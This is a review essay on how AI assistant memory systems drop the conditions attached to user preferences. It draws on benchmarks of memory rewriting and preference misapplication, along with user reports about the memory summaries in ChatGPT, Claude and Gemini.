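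The request for accuracy included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. Across the models that received it, the odds of a broad conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with the plain request (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3), though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might make it more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant tends to make them think of one, but they didn't test this explanation and tried only one wording. A general warning against inaccuracy doesn't specify what to keep, so this result doesn't show whether a specific instruction to preserve conditions and exceptions, like the one in *DyadMem*, would work.

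Making the output less random had a clearer benefit. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0, the least random setting, than at 0.7.

A text can be shortened without broadening its conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee also collected medical experts' summaries of the full articles from the newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch*. These didn't contain significantly more broad conclusions than the articles, but the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts were writing for other experts, so a press officer might have overgeneralized more.

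The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The measure is also partly grammatical, since it counts a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as broadening even if the finding does apply today. User profiles normally use the present tense because the assistant needs Ruth's current preferences. A summarizer that always writes "likes" and "is" makes the same change each time it records a single event, whether or not the event supports a present-tense claim.

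### Rewriting the same memory many times

An assistant may revise a profile after every conversation, so a small error in one version can carry over into the next. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied repeated rewriting in agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. After each task or group of tasks, a model rewrote a set of general lessons for later use. The lessons covered puzzles, online shopping and simulated household chores, not users' preferences.

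In one experiment, the researchers selected 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. Each puzzle shows colored grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule. GPT-5.4 then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and tried the same puzzles again with the lessons in its prompt. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it solved 18 of the 19. When it updated them after every puzzle and went through the set ten times, it solved only 10.

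According to the abstract, GPT-5.4 failed on 54% of these puzzles, but that figure is close to its accuracy. It solved 10 of 19 (52.6%), so it failed on about 47%. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, average accuracy was 55.8% with streamed updates (after every puzzle) and 70.0% with batched ones. Batching was still better, but its average was well below the near-perfect result of the first run.

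Luck probably also contributed to the starting score of 100%. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 ten times without memory and selected the 33 puzzles it solved in at least half of the runs. If it had reliably solved 19 of them, its average on the set would have been at least 79%, but it was 58.5%. With lessons, the average was 55.1% after one pass and 38.5% after ten. The drop from 55.1% to 38.5% is better evidence of damage from rewriting, because both figures come from runs with lessons and so don't depend on how the researchers chose the puzzles.

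The same pattern appeared in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, where streamed updates led to scores 17 to 38 percentage points lower than processing all the examples at once. Both methods used the same examples, so the difference came from how the model processed them.

### Raw episodes and merged lessons

To find out which part of an update causes the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could do when it added each of 400 solved puzzles to its memory. They then tested it on 50 new puzzles. Without any memory, it solved 38.6%.

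| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Write no lessons and keep the solved puzzles | 76.6% |

The solved puzzles were more useful than any lessons drawn from them. Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step. The table supports this only weakly, because banning rewriting and changing nothing else gained 6.8 points, no more than the standard deviation between runs with rewriting. Allowing deletion or hiding the old lessons made a larger difference. But hiding them isn't practical for long, because the model then can't avoid duplicates and the memory fills up.

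Mem0's change from overwriting entries to only adding them partly fits these results. But deleting bad lessons also helped, and a system that only adds entries can't do that. Updating less often helped too. The model reached 59.0% when it could rewrite lessons but processed 32 puzzles at a time.

In the household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 52% of the time without memory, 91% with records of individual episodes, and between 57% and 75% with three published methods for writing lessons. But in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, a lesson-writing method did best with two of the four models.

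The records in these comparisons were themselves summaries, each written by a model from a single episode. Summarizing one episode at a time apparently did little harm compared with merging many episodes into general lessons. Kim and colleagues' results with simulated users are consistent with this, since models mostly wrote better replies with separate notes on each session than with the full dialogues. For Ruth, this favors keeping separate notes about the train times and the crash, at least until the system has good evidence for a rule that covers both.

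### How a lesson loses its condition

Zhang and colleagues identify three causes of faulty lessons. The model groups episodes that don't belong together, it removes the conditions under which a lesson applies, or it works from such a narrow range of examples that the lesson fits only those. The third cause would turn Ruth's "when debugging" into "when writing Python".

The removal of conditions is the closest parallel to a flat rule, and it happened in one memory from the household tasks. After 20 updates, the memory listed a separate plan for each type of task. The plan for looking at an object under a light was to bring the object to the desk lamp and turn the lamp on. After 200 updates, 21 of the 38 entries began with a version of the advice to always light objects with the desk lamp, although only 8 of the 48 test tasks needed a lamp. Two smaller models had completed 35 of the 48 tasks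 with the memory from 20 updates, but with the version from 200 updates they did about as well as with no memory.

The memory applied the advice for one task in six to all of them. If brevity or average accuracy had determined which rule survived, it should have kept the advice that suited most tasks. A missing condition can therefore turn the exception into the general rule. Ruth's profile, for example, would lose "likes short answers" and keep "always explain every step", so she would get a long reply about train times.

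Another example, from the puzzles, shows an exception changing while the general rule stays almost the same. The lesson was that when a large frame surrounds some of the objects in a grid, the frame and everything outside it should be erased. The first version added that the remaining objects are sometimes mirrored. A later version said instead that they sometimes change color, and the final version said only that they sometimes move. Each revision kept only the latest variation. A profile could similarly go from "short answers, except when debugging" to "short answers, except when planning a trip" without any sign that it once had a different exception.

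A rule can appear better supported as it becomes vaguer. One of the memory systems gave each rule a score that rose when the model agreed with the rule or edited it. The top rule at first gave specific advice for tasks that ask the agent to examine one object using another, and had a score of 28. By update 80, it had become general advice to prefer the simplest useful action. By update 200, its score was 99, but many of those points came from earlier versions. Similarly, if a user profile says that ten conversations support "likes short answers", someone would have to check whether all ten supported the current wording.

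Merging can also happen suddenly. In one run, the memory had 50 entries totaling about 48,500 characters. A single update replaced them with one 1,960-character entry meant to cover every type of task, and the largest of three models then completed 24 of 48 test tasks, down from 37. The limit was 50 entries, so the model did not have to merge them all.

These examples show how conditions disappear but not how often. The paper lists deleted exceptions among the faults in the memories but gives no count. It does report that lessons written jointly for a series of science tasks accumulated overgeneralized entries about five times as fast as lessons written for each task alone. A language model labeled the entries as overgeneralized, and the figures are running totals, so they would also be higher if the joint memory had more entries overall.

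### Claims that stay in memory

Sun and colleagues ran a small experiment on memories about users. Two invented people each gave an assistant three facts and then sent messages over eight rounds. Each of the twelve models updated its notes after every message. GPT-5.5's notes contained an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round and 125 after the eighth. In the notes of the five models that added the most, only 0.4% to 5% of entries disappeared per round.

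Some of this growth is due to the instructions, which prohibited removing an entry unless a new message directly contradicted it. The users also kept providing information, and the count includes well-supported inferences. At the other extreme, GPT-5.4-nano's notes stayed at about 15 attributes, with 82% disappearing each round. The model may have replaced its notes or only reworded them.

Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it. In their example, GPT-5.5 had recorded that someone led an "urban professional lifestyle" and kept the entry after the person described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. That message makes the entry doubtful but doesn't directly contradict it, so the model may have been following its instructions. Similarly, if Ruth later asks for a good restaurant near the station, her message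 wouldn't contradict "is vegetarian", so that entry could stay too.

With only two people, this experiment can't provide a reliable rate.

### What a test of one-off remarks would need

Of these results, the tendency to broaden conclusions probably applies best to profiles, because a profile summarizer also has to shorten text that contains qualifications. The rates don't carry over, since messages to an assistant are much less formal than medical abstracts. MirageBench is about users, but its rate of 41.6% mostly measures invention in tasks that call for invention, so it doesn't show that two-fifths of a typical profile is false. The agents' lessons show that repeated merging can remove conditions even when every example is correct. It is unclear how quickly this would happen to a profile, because puzzles have one right answer and users can object when an assistant gets their preferences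 wrong.

A direct test could use transcripts that differ in only one message. In one version, the user orders a vegetarian pizza because guests don't eat meat. In another, the user orders the same pizza without giving a reason, and in a third, the user mentions being vegetarian. A summarizer should write "is vegetarian" only for the third. Some transcripts would also need to include a lasting wish that the user mentions only once, like Ruth's about spiders, because otherwise a summarizer that ignored everything it saw only once would get a perfect score.

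The researchers should score the profile's text before testing any replies. The scoring should distinguish four outcomes: the summarizer left the order out, recorded it with the occasion, noted a possible tendency, or stated a trait. MirageBench's four labels don't separate these outcomes. If the true rate of unjustified traits were around 20%, measuring it to within five percentage points would take about 250 independent remarks. To measure the effect of repeated rewriting, the researchers could add unrelated conversations and check the same entry after 1, 10 and 50 updates, then compare it with a profile written from the whole transcript in one pass.

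Tests with invented users could show whether the summarizer goes beyond the evidence, but not how often its inferences are wrong, because many people who go climbing for a weekend do like climbing. To measure the error rate, researchers would have to show real users the traits that a model inferred from their single remarks and ask which are true.

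## Experiments on how models apply a stored preference

When Ruth gets a two-line reply about her crash report, the summarizer may have dropped her debugging exception (a writing error), or the reader model may have failed to apply it (a reading error). Researchers can rule out writing errors by skipping the summarizer and putting the preference into the prompt themselves.

Most of these experiments give the reader model an unconditional preference, such as "prefers a humorous tone", and the model has to work out from the situation that it doesn't apply. They therefore test whether a model infers an unwritten exception, not whether it follows a written one. A model can use common sense to keep jokes out of a letter to the tax office, but it can't work out from common sense that Ruth wants long answers when she is debugging.

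### Jokes in letters to officials

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests such cases with 39 formal writing tasks, each with a recipient and a purpose, such as resolving a discrepancy with a tax agent. Each of its ten invented users has about 152 entries in memory, five of which are preferences about how the assistant should write: a role, a style, a tone, a marker such as emojis or bold type, and a nickname. A letter to the tax agent may use bold type but not humor.

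Three of the paper's authors independently judged which preferences suited each task, and the benchmark includes only the cases on which all three agreed. On average, 1.7 of a user's five preferences suit a task and 3.3 don't. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, checks which ones appear in the finished letter. Two rates summarize the results:

misapplication rate = unsuitable preferences applied ÷ all unsuitable preferences

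appropriate application rate = suitable preferences applied ÷ all suitable preferences

A model would score 100% on both rates if it applied every preference and 0% on both if it ignored the profile, so only the gap between the rates shows whether it can distinguish suitable preferences from unsuitable ones.

| Model | Misapplication | Appropriate application | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 46.4 |
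| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53.0% | 87.9% | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 26.5 |
| K-EXAONE 236B | 60.3% | 86.1% | 25.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68.2% | 81.5% | 13.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.3% | 87.4% | 13.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.5% | 49.8% | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.0% | 68.8% | 10.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 84.6% | 82.9% | −1.8 |

Even GPT-5.2, which had the largest gap, applied two in five of the unsuitable preferences. In one letter, a model addressed a bank's loan officer as "Financial Wizard", and another letter presented a legal dispute as a school newsletter. The models found it especially hard to leave out nicknames and markers such as emojis. All ten models could list every preference when asked, so forgetting can't explain the results. The researchers had also removed tasks on which people might disagree about the right tone, such as negotiating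 with a former partner, so the remaining cases were not especially subtle.

Yoon and colleagues report that models which follow suitable preferences more often also misapply unsuitable ones more often. This pattern is weaker across models than they suggest, with a rank correlation of only about 0.38 between the two rates. Six of the models have appropriate application rates between 86% and 89%, but their misapplication rates range from 41% to 86%. A model can evidently misapply far fewer preferences without following fewer of the suitable ones.

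### Reasoning and instructions

Comparisons within a single model give better evidence of a link. Yoon and colleagues tested Qwen3 235B and K-EXAONE with and without explicit reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before replying. Reasoning raised both rates in both models. In one published failure, the model turned the user's preferences into a checklist and ticked off the sarcastic tone and the newsletter format, but did not check whether they suited the recipient.

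The standard prompt may have encouraged this. It included an instruction that the memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed", wording that Yoon and colleagues took from a template for ChatGPT's memory. They then added an instruction to include only preferences appropriate for the task and to suppress any that would violate its norms.

| Model | Misapplication, standard prompt | Misapplication, added instruction | Change in appropriate application |
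|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | −3.8 points |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53.0% | 14.0% | −3.2 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | −0.8 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | −2.8 points |

With the instruction, Gemini 3 Pro went from the highest misapplication rate of the four models to the lowest. It must already have been able to tell that a joke didn't belong in a letter to an official, but it did so only when the prompt called for it. The instruction also made reasoning an advantage, since the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B was then more selective than the non-reasoning version. A high misapplication rate in this benchmark therefore depends as much on the prompt as on the model.

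Instructions help less when the exception depends on everyday circumstances instead of well-known etiquette. In *PairPref*, the benchmark with the hand-poured coffee and the self-serve urn, Lu and colleagues tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 1,227 pairs of situations. The stored preference should guide the answer in only one situation of each pair. The standard prompt already told the models to use memories when relevant and not to force them into the answer.

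When the models chose from four ready-made replies, they handled both situations correctly in 24% to 66% of pairs. When they wrote their own replies, they succeeded in only 4% to 18% of pairs, and in 71% to 92% they used the preference in both situations. The figures for written replies were almost the same in pairs where the model had chosen correctly both times, so recognizing the right reply didn't lead a model to write one. A stricter prompt, which distinguished whether a preference is true from whether it applies, reduced how often Claude Opus 5 wrongly used a preference in the multiple-choice version from 11.5% to 3.6%, but it had less effect on the replies that models wrote themselves.

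The low success rates partly reflect strict scoring. When Claude Opus 5 was given replies to choose from, it selected the ordinary coffee that the user could afford. When it wrote its own reply, it recommended skipping the urn and going to another shop later, and this counted as a failure. But someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might well agree with that advice. Lu and colleagues also excluded replies that gave one recommendation for each situation, though a user might find them helpful.

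### Why models use preferences that don't fit

In a third benchmark, RPEval, models classify whether a stored preference should be ignored, support the answer, or dominate it. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) report in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* that people identified 86% of the preferences that should be ignored, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1 and 12% for GPT-5. They conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but the smallest model they tested, Qwen2.5-7B, scored lowest, at 6%.

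Their proposed cause is attraction bias, a model's tendency to reuse words and styles already in the prompt. In their example, a user asks for a gift for a cat, and an unrelated preference in memory makes words such as "reunion" and "lively" more likely, so the reply shifts toward the topic of a party. This would explain why a short, emphatic profile entry can affect an unrelated reply.

Feng, Gan and colleagues also found that a reminder to judge whether memories were relevant didn't help. On RPEval, accuracy stayed at about 40%. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, it fell from 55% to 24%. A more elaborate method raised accuracy on those failures to 83%. It makes the model compare the user's request with the one the user would probably have written if they wanted the preference applied. For example, the model would consider whether Ruth would have worded her request for an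 invitation the same way if she wanted it to be spider-free. The method could make its own mistakes, since Ruth may leave out a wish because she expects the assistant to remember it.

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in retrieval and attention. On their 1,700 questions, adding memory to assistants lowered the overall score by 26% to 61%, though that score covers flattery and repetition as well as unnecessary personal references. On questions unrelated to anything in memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for avoiding such references when it had no memory, 77.6 with plain retrieval, and 48.2 with Mem0. The first score is high largely because a model without memory has nothing personal to mention.

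The memory systems returned entries even when none was relevant, and the models gave each word of those entries more than twice as much attention as each word of the question. Attention measurements don't prove that the entries caused the unwanted references. The retrieval result suggests keeping irrelevant entries out of the prompt, for example by grouping memories by domain, which would be simpler than changing the model.

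### From one object to another

A model can also apply a preference to things the user never applied it to. Someone may prefer Python for AWS Lambda functions, small programs that run on Amazon's servers, without wanting Python for a phone app. *MemBubble* separates such a preference into a category (programming language), the preferred option (Python) and the scenario (AWS Lambda functions). The test question then asks for an option from the same category in a clearly different scenario.

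The benchmark contains 1,000 such questions, based on preferences from real conversations between users and assistants. Each model answers every question ten times, and another model groups answers that give the user essentially the same thing. If a preference spreads, the ten answers should concentrate in fewer groups. Entropy measures how varied the answers are. It is zero when all ten fall in the same group and rises as they divide more evenly among more groups.

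| What the model received | Average change in entropy compared with no memory |
|---|---|
| Full history | +2% |
| MemoryOS | −22% |
| Retrieved conversations, verbatim | −23% |
| MemoryBank | −40% |
| A-Mem | −40% |
| Mem0 | −47% |

In one case, a French-speaking user had called the jazz guitarist Pat Metheny a genius who opened new musical horizons for her. The test question asked for a musician to represent a country at a diplomatic event. With no memory, GPT-5.6-Luna named four different musicians in ten answers, most often Yo-Yo Ma. With the full history, it again named four, and Metheny wasn't among them. With every form of memory, it named him at least nine times out of ten, and some of the answers had him representing France, although he is American.

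*MemBubble* doesn't isolate reading errors as cleanly as *BenchPreS*, because most of its memory systems write their own entries. A summarizer might shorten "prefers Python for Lambda functions" to "prefers Python", and the reader model would then apply a preference that had already lost its condition. But verbatim retrieval, which leaves the user's words intact, also narrowed the answers, so narrowing can happen without a writing error.

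The full history contains those words too and had almost no effect on average. Retrieval seems to matter because it selects the conversation about Metheny and places it next to the question, which makes the conversation look relevant. The results for different history lengths are consistent with this. With MemoryOS, the model gave 1.27 fewer distinct answers than with no memory when the history contained only the conversation with the preference, but 0.40 fewer when up to 100 other conversations surrounded it.

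Three of the four systems that process conversations into memories narrowed the answers more than verbatim retrieval did. Lost scope could explain the difference, but so could the shorter text or the number of entries retrieved. Narrower answers aren't always worse, since someone who likes Python for one purpose is more likely than average to want it for another. Nobody asked the original users which answers they would have preferred.

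Instructing models to give each user a novel answer made little difference, and more reasoning tended to narrow the answers slightly further. Unlike the instruction in *BenchPreS*, the novelty instruction did not cover whether a preference applied.

### Remembering a preference without acting on it

Reader models also make the opposite error and leave out preferences that should affect the answer. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, test each of 1,000 preferences twice, in separate sessions. For a simulated user with a pollen allergy, the Know test is a direct question about seasonal allergies. The Act test is a request for a spring picnic location and a packing list, which doesn't mention the allergy. A good reply would take pollen into account. The utilization rate is the share of remembered preferences that the system also acts on:

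utilization rate = preferences that pass both tests ÷ preferences that pass the Know test

When the user stated the preference directly and the whole history was in the prompt, GPT-4o passed 99.0% of the Know tests but acted on only 37.9% of the preferences it recalled. Gemini 3.1 Flash passed 99.5% and acted on 71.9%. The share acted on was lowest for health-related preferences, where mistakes can be especially harmful.

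These rates may be too low. To pass the Act test, a reply had to reflect the preference better than the same model's reply without memory. If the model would have suggested an indoor picnic anyway, a reply based on the stored allergy might still fail.

To find out where the failures came from, Feng, Ma and Chersoni examined 722 cases in which Mem0, with GPT-4o-mini as the reader model, had passed the Know test but failed the Act test. They repeated the Act test with the original conversation in the prompt, which fixed 31% of the failures. Another 53% were fixed only by a plain statement such as "This user has a pollen allergy". The remaining 16% failed even with the plain statement.

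That last group is the smallest and consists of reading errors in the strict sense. The result favors written profiles, because a short explicit sentence often worked when the user's own words didn't. But the experiment used a small, older model, and the sentences contained no conditions.

A model can use a preferred tone or nickname in any reply without further reasoning, but it will take a pollen allergy into account when discussing a picnic only if it connects picnics with grass and flowers. This may explain why a model puts jokes in a tax letter but overlooks the allergy. If so, Ruth's assistant would use her preference for short answers everywhere and overlook her nephew's allergy when she orders satay. The experiments used different models and prompts, so they don't establish this explanation.

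### Credit for leaving a preference out

*BenchPreS*, published in March 2026, counts every unsuitable preference that a model applies, and RPEval and *OP-Bench* penalize similar errors. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in June, claims that no current preference benchmark scores an agent that correctly declines to apply a preference it once held. Because of *BenchPreS*, that was already wrong as a general statement. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) usefully allows a preference to inform an answer and counts misuse only when the preference controls a part of the decision outside its scope.

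The words "once held" suggest a narrower claim that is easier to defend. Ding and colleagues also worry about preferences that have lapsed and preferences whose scope grows over time. In their example, a preference for fast checkout gradually becomes permission to skip purchase confirmation. *BenchPreS* can't detect either problem, because all its preferences are still valid and each test is a single letter. Jiang and colleagues' benchmark does penalize answers based on outdated preferences, but in its pizza example a new preference replaces the old one. If Ruth withdrew her preference for short answers without stating a new one, the assistant should return to its default length, and *BenchPreS* wouldn't show whether it did.

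### The value of a preserved condition

A condition in the profile helps only when the reader model applies it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the summarizer keeps Ruth's debugging exception in 70% of profiles, and that the reader model follows it in 60% of debugging requests when the profile includes it. If she gets a short answer the rest of the time, she will see every step in 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of her debugging requests. A summarizer that always kept the exception would raise this only to 60%.

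These experiments can't be used to find the real value of that 60%, because none of them compares replies to the same request with and without a written condition in the profile. Garg and colleagues used written conditions and found few reasoning errors, but they asked directly about the behavior the rule governed. Their test is closer to a Know test than to an Act test, so the result is weak evidence that a model would follow Ruth's exception when she pastes an error message.

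The results suggest saving a profile's limited space for preferences that a general instruction can't cover. Such an instruction can prevent many mistakes that etiquette already rules out, as it did in *BenchPreS*, so a profile needn't say that Ruth wants no jokes in letters to the tax office. It should include her debugging exception, which the model couldn't guess, and describe it in terms the reader model can recognize in a request. "When I paste an error message or ask why code fails" is longer than "when debugging", but Ruth's request is more likely to match it.

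## Reports from users of deployed assistants

People who use ChatGPT or Claude can compare what the assistant has recorded about them with what they meant. How well they can do this depends on how much of the profile the company shows them, which has changed several times in ChatGPT.

### From saved entries to a written summary

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT on February 13, 2024. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details by itself, then view the entries in settings and delete them one at a time. On April 10, 2025, the company added "chat history", its term for insights that ChatGPT gathers from all of a user's past conversations.

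OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that a background process reads past chats and writes memories without being asked. For a year, this process only supplemented the saved entries because it wasn't good enough to replace them. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, on June 4, 2026, the company began introducing a version that updates memories automatically and shows users a "memory summary". Users can switch back to the list of entries, which OpenAI now calls the legacy system. In September, Exame's *Como ver o que o ChatGPT lembra sobre você* (2026) reported that some accounts showed a summary while others still showed a list.

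OpenAI made the change mainly because saved entries go out of date. The new system is supposed to revise "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This could help with Ruth's pizza, because "tonight" also refers to a date that passes, but not with her debugging exception, which has no end date.

Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, ChatGPT followed preferences 71.3% of the time in 2026, up from 55.3% in 2025. One such test, in OpenAI's example, checks whether a user who has said "I'm vegetarian" gets vegetarian meal suggestions. A system that turned every preference into an unconditional rule could do well on questions like that.

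One of OpenAI's demonstrations is more encouraging. In a travel plan for Singapore, ChatGPT treats the user's preference for strong air conditioning as essential, but advises against crowded food halls only at busy times. Either the memory recorded how much each preference mattered or the model guessed sensibly. OpenAI chose the example, so it doesn't show how typical such results are.

### A summary of a summary

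Before June 2026, ChatGPT's settings didn't show the profile that the background process wrote. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, describes in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* how he got ChatGPT to print his profile by asking for all text under certain headings, "complete and verbatim". Much of it described his technical interests, but it also called him an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans.

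Willison's profile kept at least one condition. According to the profile, he sometimes takes a lighthearted or theatrical approach, "especially when discussing creative topics", but always expects practical content underneath. He had worried that asking ChatGPT to play a Russian walrus would affect his serious work, and this entry and others reassured him a little. He still objected to ChatGPT adding all this material to his prompts without his permission.

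A year later, Khemani (2026), in *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System*, described an error in his own profile, which he had also obtained with a special prompt. The profile listed trips to both Thailand and Turkey in 2025, on overlapping dates. He had used ChatGPT to choose between the two countries and went only to Thailand, so the profile had recorded two options as two events. If ChatGPT reproduced the profile accurately, the error arose when the profile was written. Khemani was less bothered by the mistake than by ChatGPT's failure to detect the overlap and ask him about it.

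Khemani also claims that the summary introduced in June 2026 is a second summary, which a language model writes from this profile. He reconstructs these systems from the outside, but OpenAI confirms his main point in its announcement, which says users can review the memories "through a summary of them". His other details are only his own observations, including that his profile was almost 4,000 tokens long and that ChatGPT updates profiles every few days.

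The second summary makes it harder for Ruth to find out what happened to her exception. If the page shows only "likes short answers", the exception may still be in the underlying profile. She could test this by pasting an error message into a new chat. A long reply would suggest that the exception had survived, but a short one wouldn't prove that it was lost.

### What users can see, correct and trace

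Anthropic announced a memory summary for Claude in September 2025, at first for Team and Enterprise accounts. Willison, in *9 posts tagged “llm-memory”*, quotes the company's promise that users can see exactly what Claude remembers and update it by chatting with Claude. According to Khemani, the page in Claude's settings shows the profile itself, about 1,000 tokens of complete sentences, and it still did in mid-2026.

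The table compares this with ChatGPT's controls, which OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* listed in late October 2026. Some are available only on certain plans or in certain regions.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| See | A high-level summary that may omit details, or the legacy list of entries | The profile itself, according to Khemani |
| Correct | Type a correction, highlight a passage and correct it, or choose "Don't mention this again" | Ask for a change, after which Claude rewrites the profile; remove earlier change requests |
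| Trace | "Sources" under a reply can show the chats, entries or files that contributed to it | Searches of past chats appear as visible steps in the conversation |
| Separate | Optional project-only memory | A separate memory for each project |

The sources could help Ruth trace the false entry. If ChatGPT suggested a lentil curry because she "is vegetarian", the link under the reply might lead to her pizza order, which would show that it was the guests who didn't eat meat. OpenAI warns that the sources may not show everything that influenced a reply. They also can't help her find the wish about spiders if ChatGPT never recorded it. Claude shows when it searches old conversations, but it doesn't link a sentence in its profile of a user to the conversation it came from.

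Removing an entry completely takes more work than correcting it. "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place, and deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved entry made from it. OpenAI tells users who want to remove saved information to delete the entry, the chat where they first shared it, and anything else that contains it. Ruth might have to delete her record of the pizza order to stop ChatGPT from treating her as a vegetarian.

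Companies also have a reason not to show users their full profiles. Willison quotes Mikhail Parakhin, who recalls that when Microsoft introduced memory in Bing, the team first planned to let people see and edit their profiles. Users took offense at entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", so the team hid the profiles, which stopped the complaints but did not make the entries more accurate.

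Anthropic seems to recognize that summaries lose details. It offers people moving to Claude from another service a prompt for listing everything their old assistant has stored. The prompt calls for the user's own words where possible and includes the instruction "Do not summarize, group, or omit any entries." But it can't recover conditions the old assistant has already dropped.

### An instruction recorded as a belief

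In *Memory Summary should distinguish user profile from AI behavior preferences*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user reports telling ChatGPT how to handle responses and memory. The memory summary then said that the user believes in "analyzing the current situation and changing only what is necessary" when evaluating information. The user says this was only an instruction to the assistant, never a belief.

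The sentence keeps most of the instruction's content but changes its scope. If an instruction to change only what is necessary is recorded as a belief in minimal change, an assistant might rewrite good paragraphs of a draft that it should leave alone, and later advise the user against switching careers. In Ruth's case, "take me through every step" would become "believes in working methodically", which wouldn't prompt the reader model to write a longer answer and might not be true of her.

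The author wanted to remove or replace the one wrong sentence but could find only a way to add text, so they added explanatory notes to the profile instead. According to OpenAI's release notes for June 12, 2026, users can highlight any part of the summary to correct it. The post may predate that feature, or the feature may not have reached the author's account, since OpenAI was still rolling it out.

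This is one person's report, and it doesn't quote the original instruction, so readers can't judge how easy it was to misread. The visible text is a summary of another profile, so the underlying entry might have recorded the instruction correctly. The author suspects that the error also affects replies, which is plausible but untested, and the report doesn't describe a reply that went wrong.

Google's Gemini has made a similar mistake. TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary* reports that Gemini mistook some of the reviewer's experiments with the assistant for his actual interests. He thought it otherwise distinguished well between casual remarks and lasting facts.

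### Exceptions and priorities in saved entries

Deltarune makes a more general complaint in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, arguing that a generated summary can't preserve precise details, exceptions, priorities or intentions as reliably as entries the user saves deliberately. Deltarune reports that ChatGPT reuses unwanted and outdated information, but gives no example of an exception that the summary lost.

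Another user in the thread had saved entries about how ChatGPT should work, such as patching drafts instead of rewriting them and when to ask clarifying questions. This user says replies have been more flattering and facetious since the change. Someone else worries that detailed business records could shrink to "the user works in jewelry", but does not report that this has happened.

Someone who signs as Mark G. replied that the summary isn't intended to replace saved memories, and later passed the feedback to OpenAI's team. Both systems still exist, but the summary is newer, and OpenAI's help page presents them as alternatives that users can switch between. The users' concern about the word "legacy" is therefore understandable.

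Deltarune is probably right that separate entries protect exceptions better, because a user can read each one and nothing merges it with the others. This fits the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which merging lessons did more damage than keeping records of single episodes. But ChatGPT also wrote the entries in the original system, so it could have saved "likes short answers" without the exception. Entries also go out of date. Khemani's list still shows his trip to Bengaluru as upcoming, although he gave his talk in San Francisco.

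Users who want to keep an exception can also write it in ChatGPT's custom instructions, a text field for direct guidance. One participant in the thread complained that the field was too small, and on July 15, 2026, OpenAI raised the limit for paying users from 1,500 to 5,000 characters. Ruth's three wishes would fit easily. But she would have to know in advance which of them ChatGPT was likely to lose, and automatic memory was supposed to save her that work.

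### Keeping contexts apart

Even a correct profile entry can cause trouble outside its scope. Willison gave ChatGPT a photo of a dog and asked it to dress her in a pelican costume. The resulting picture included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town in California where he lives. When he asked why, ChatGPT answered that the sign suited the setting and that he had mentioned being there before. A model's explanation of its own behavior isn't strong evidence, but his profile did include the town.

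The user corrected the picture with one message, "ditch the sign", but in another case he had to restart an experiment. He was testing whether a model could work out where a photo was taken when he realized that it could get his location from earlier chats.

Willison asked for memory that stays within a project, so that he could learn woodworking from an imaginary pangolin without affecting his other chats. OpenAI released such an option in August 2025. With project-only memory, ChatGPT uses only conversations from the same project and does not carry what it learns there into chats outside it. Since August 2026, users have also been able to change this setting for many existing projects.

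A project supplies a condition that the summarizer doesn't have to write down. If Ruth did all her debugging in one project, "wants every step explained" could be stored there without a condition and still be correct. But the separation also keeps out preferences that should apply everywhere. If she had mentioned the spiders in an ordinary chat, that information wouldn't be available in a project for her garden talk. And if she pasted an error message outside the coding project, she would get a short answer.

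### How often it happens

These reports show that real products lose the conditions attached to users' preferences, and what it takes to correct the errors. They can't show how often this happens, because people post when something has annoyed them and often don't notice omissions. Five complaints could come from the only five people affected, or from five among half a million if one affected user in 100,000 posts.

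*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* audited 2,050 saved entries donated by 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created about 96% of them without an explicit request, according to Mint's *ChatGPT may know more about you than you can actually realise*. So, at least in this sample, few saved entries were the deliberate instructions that Deltarune has in mind.

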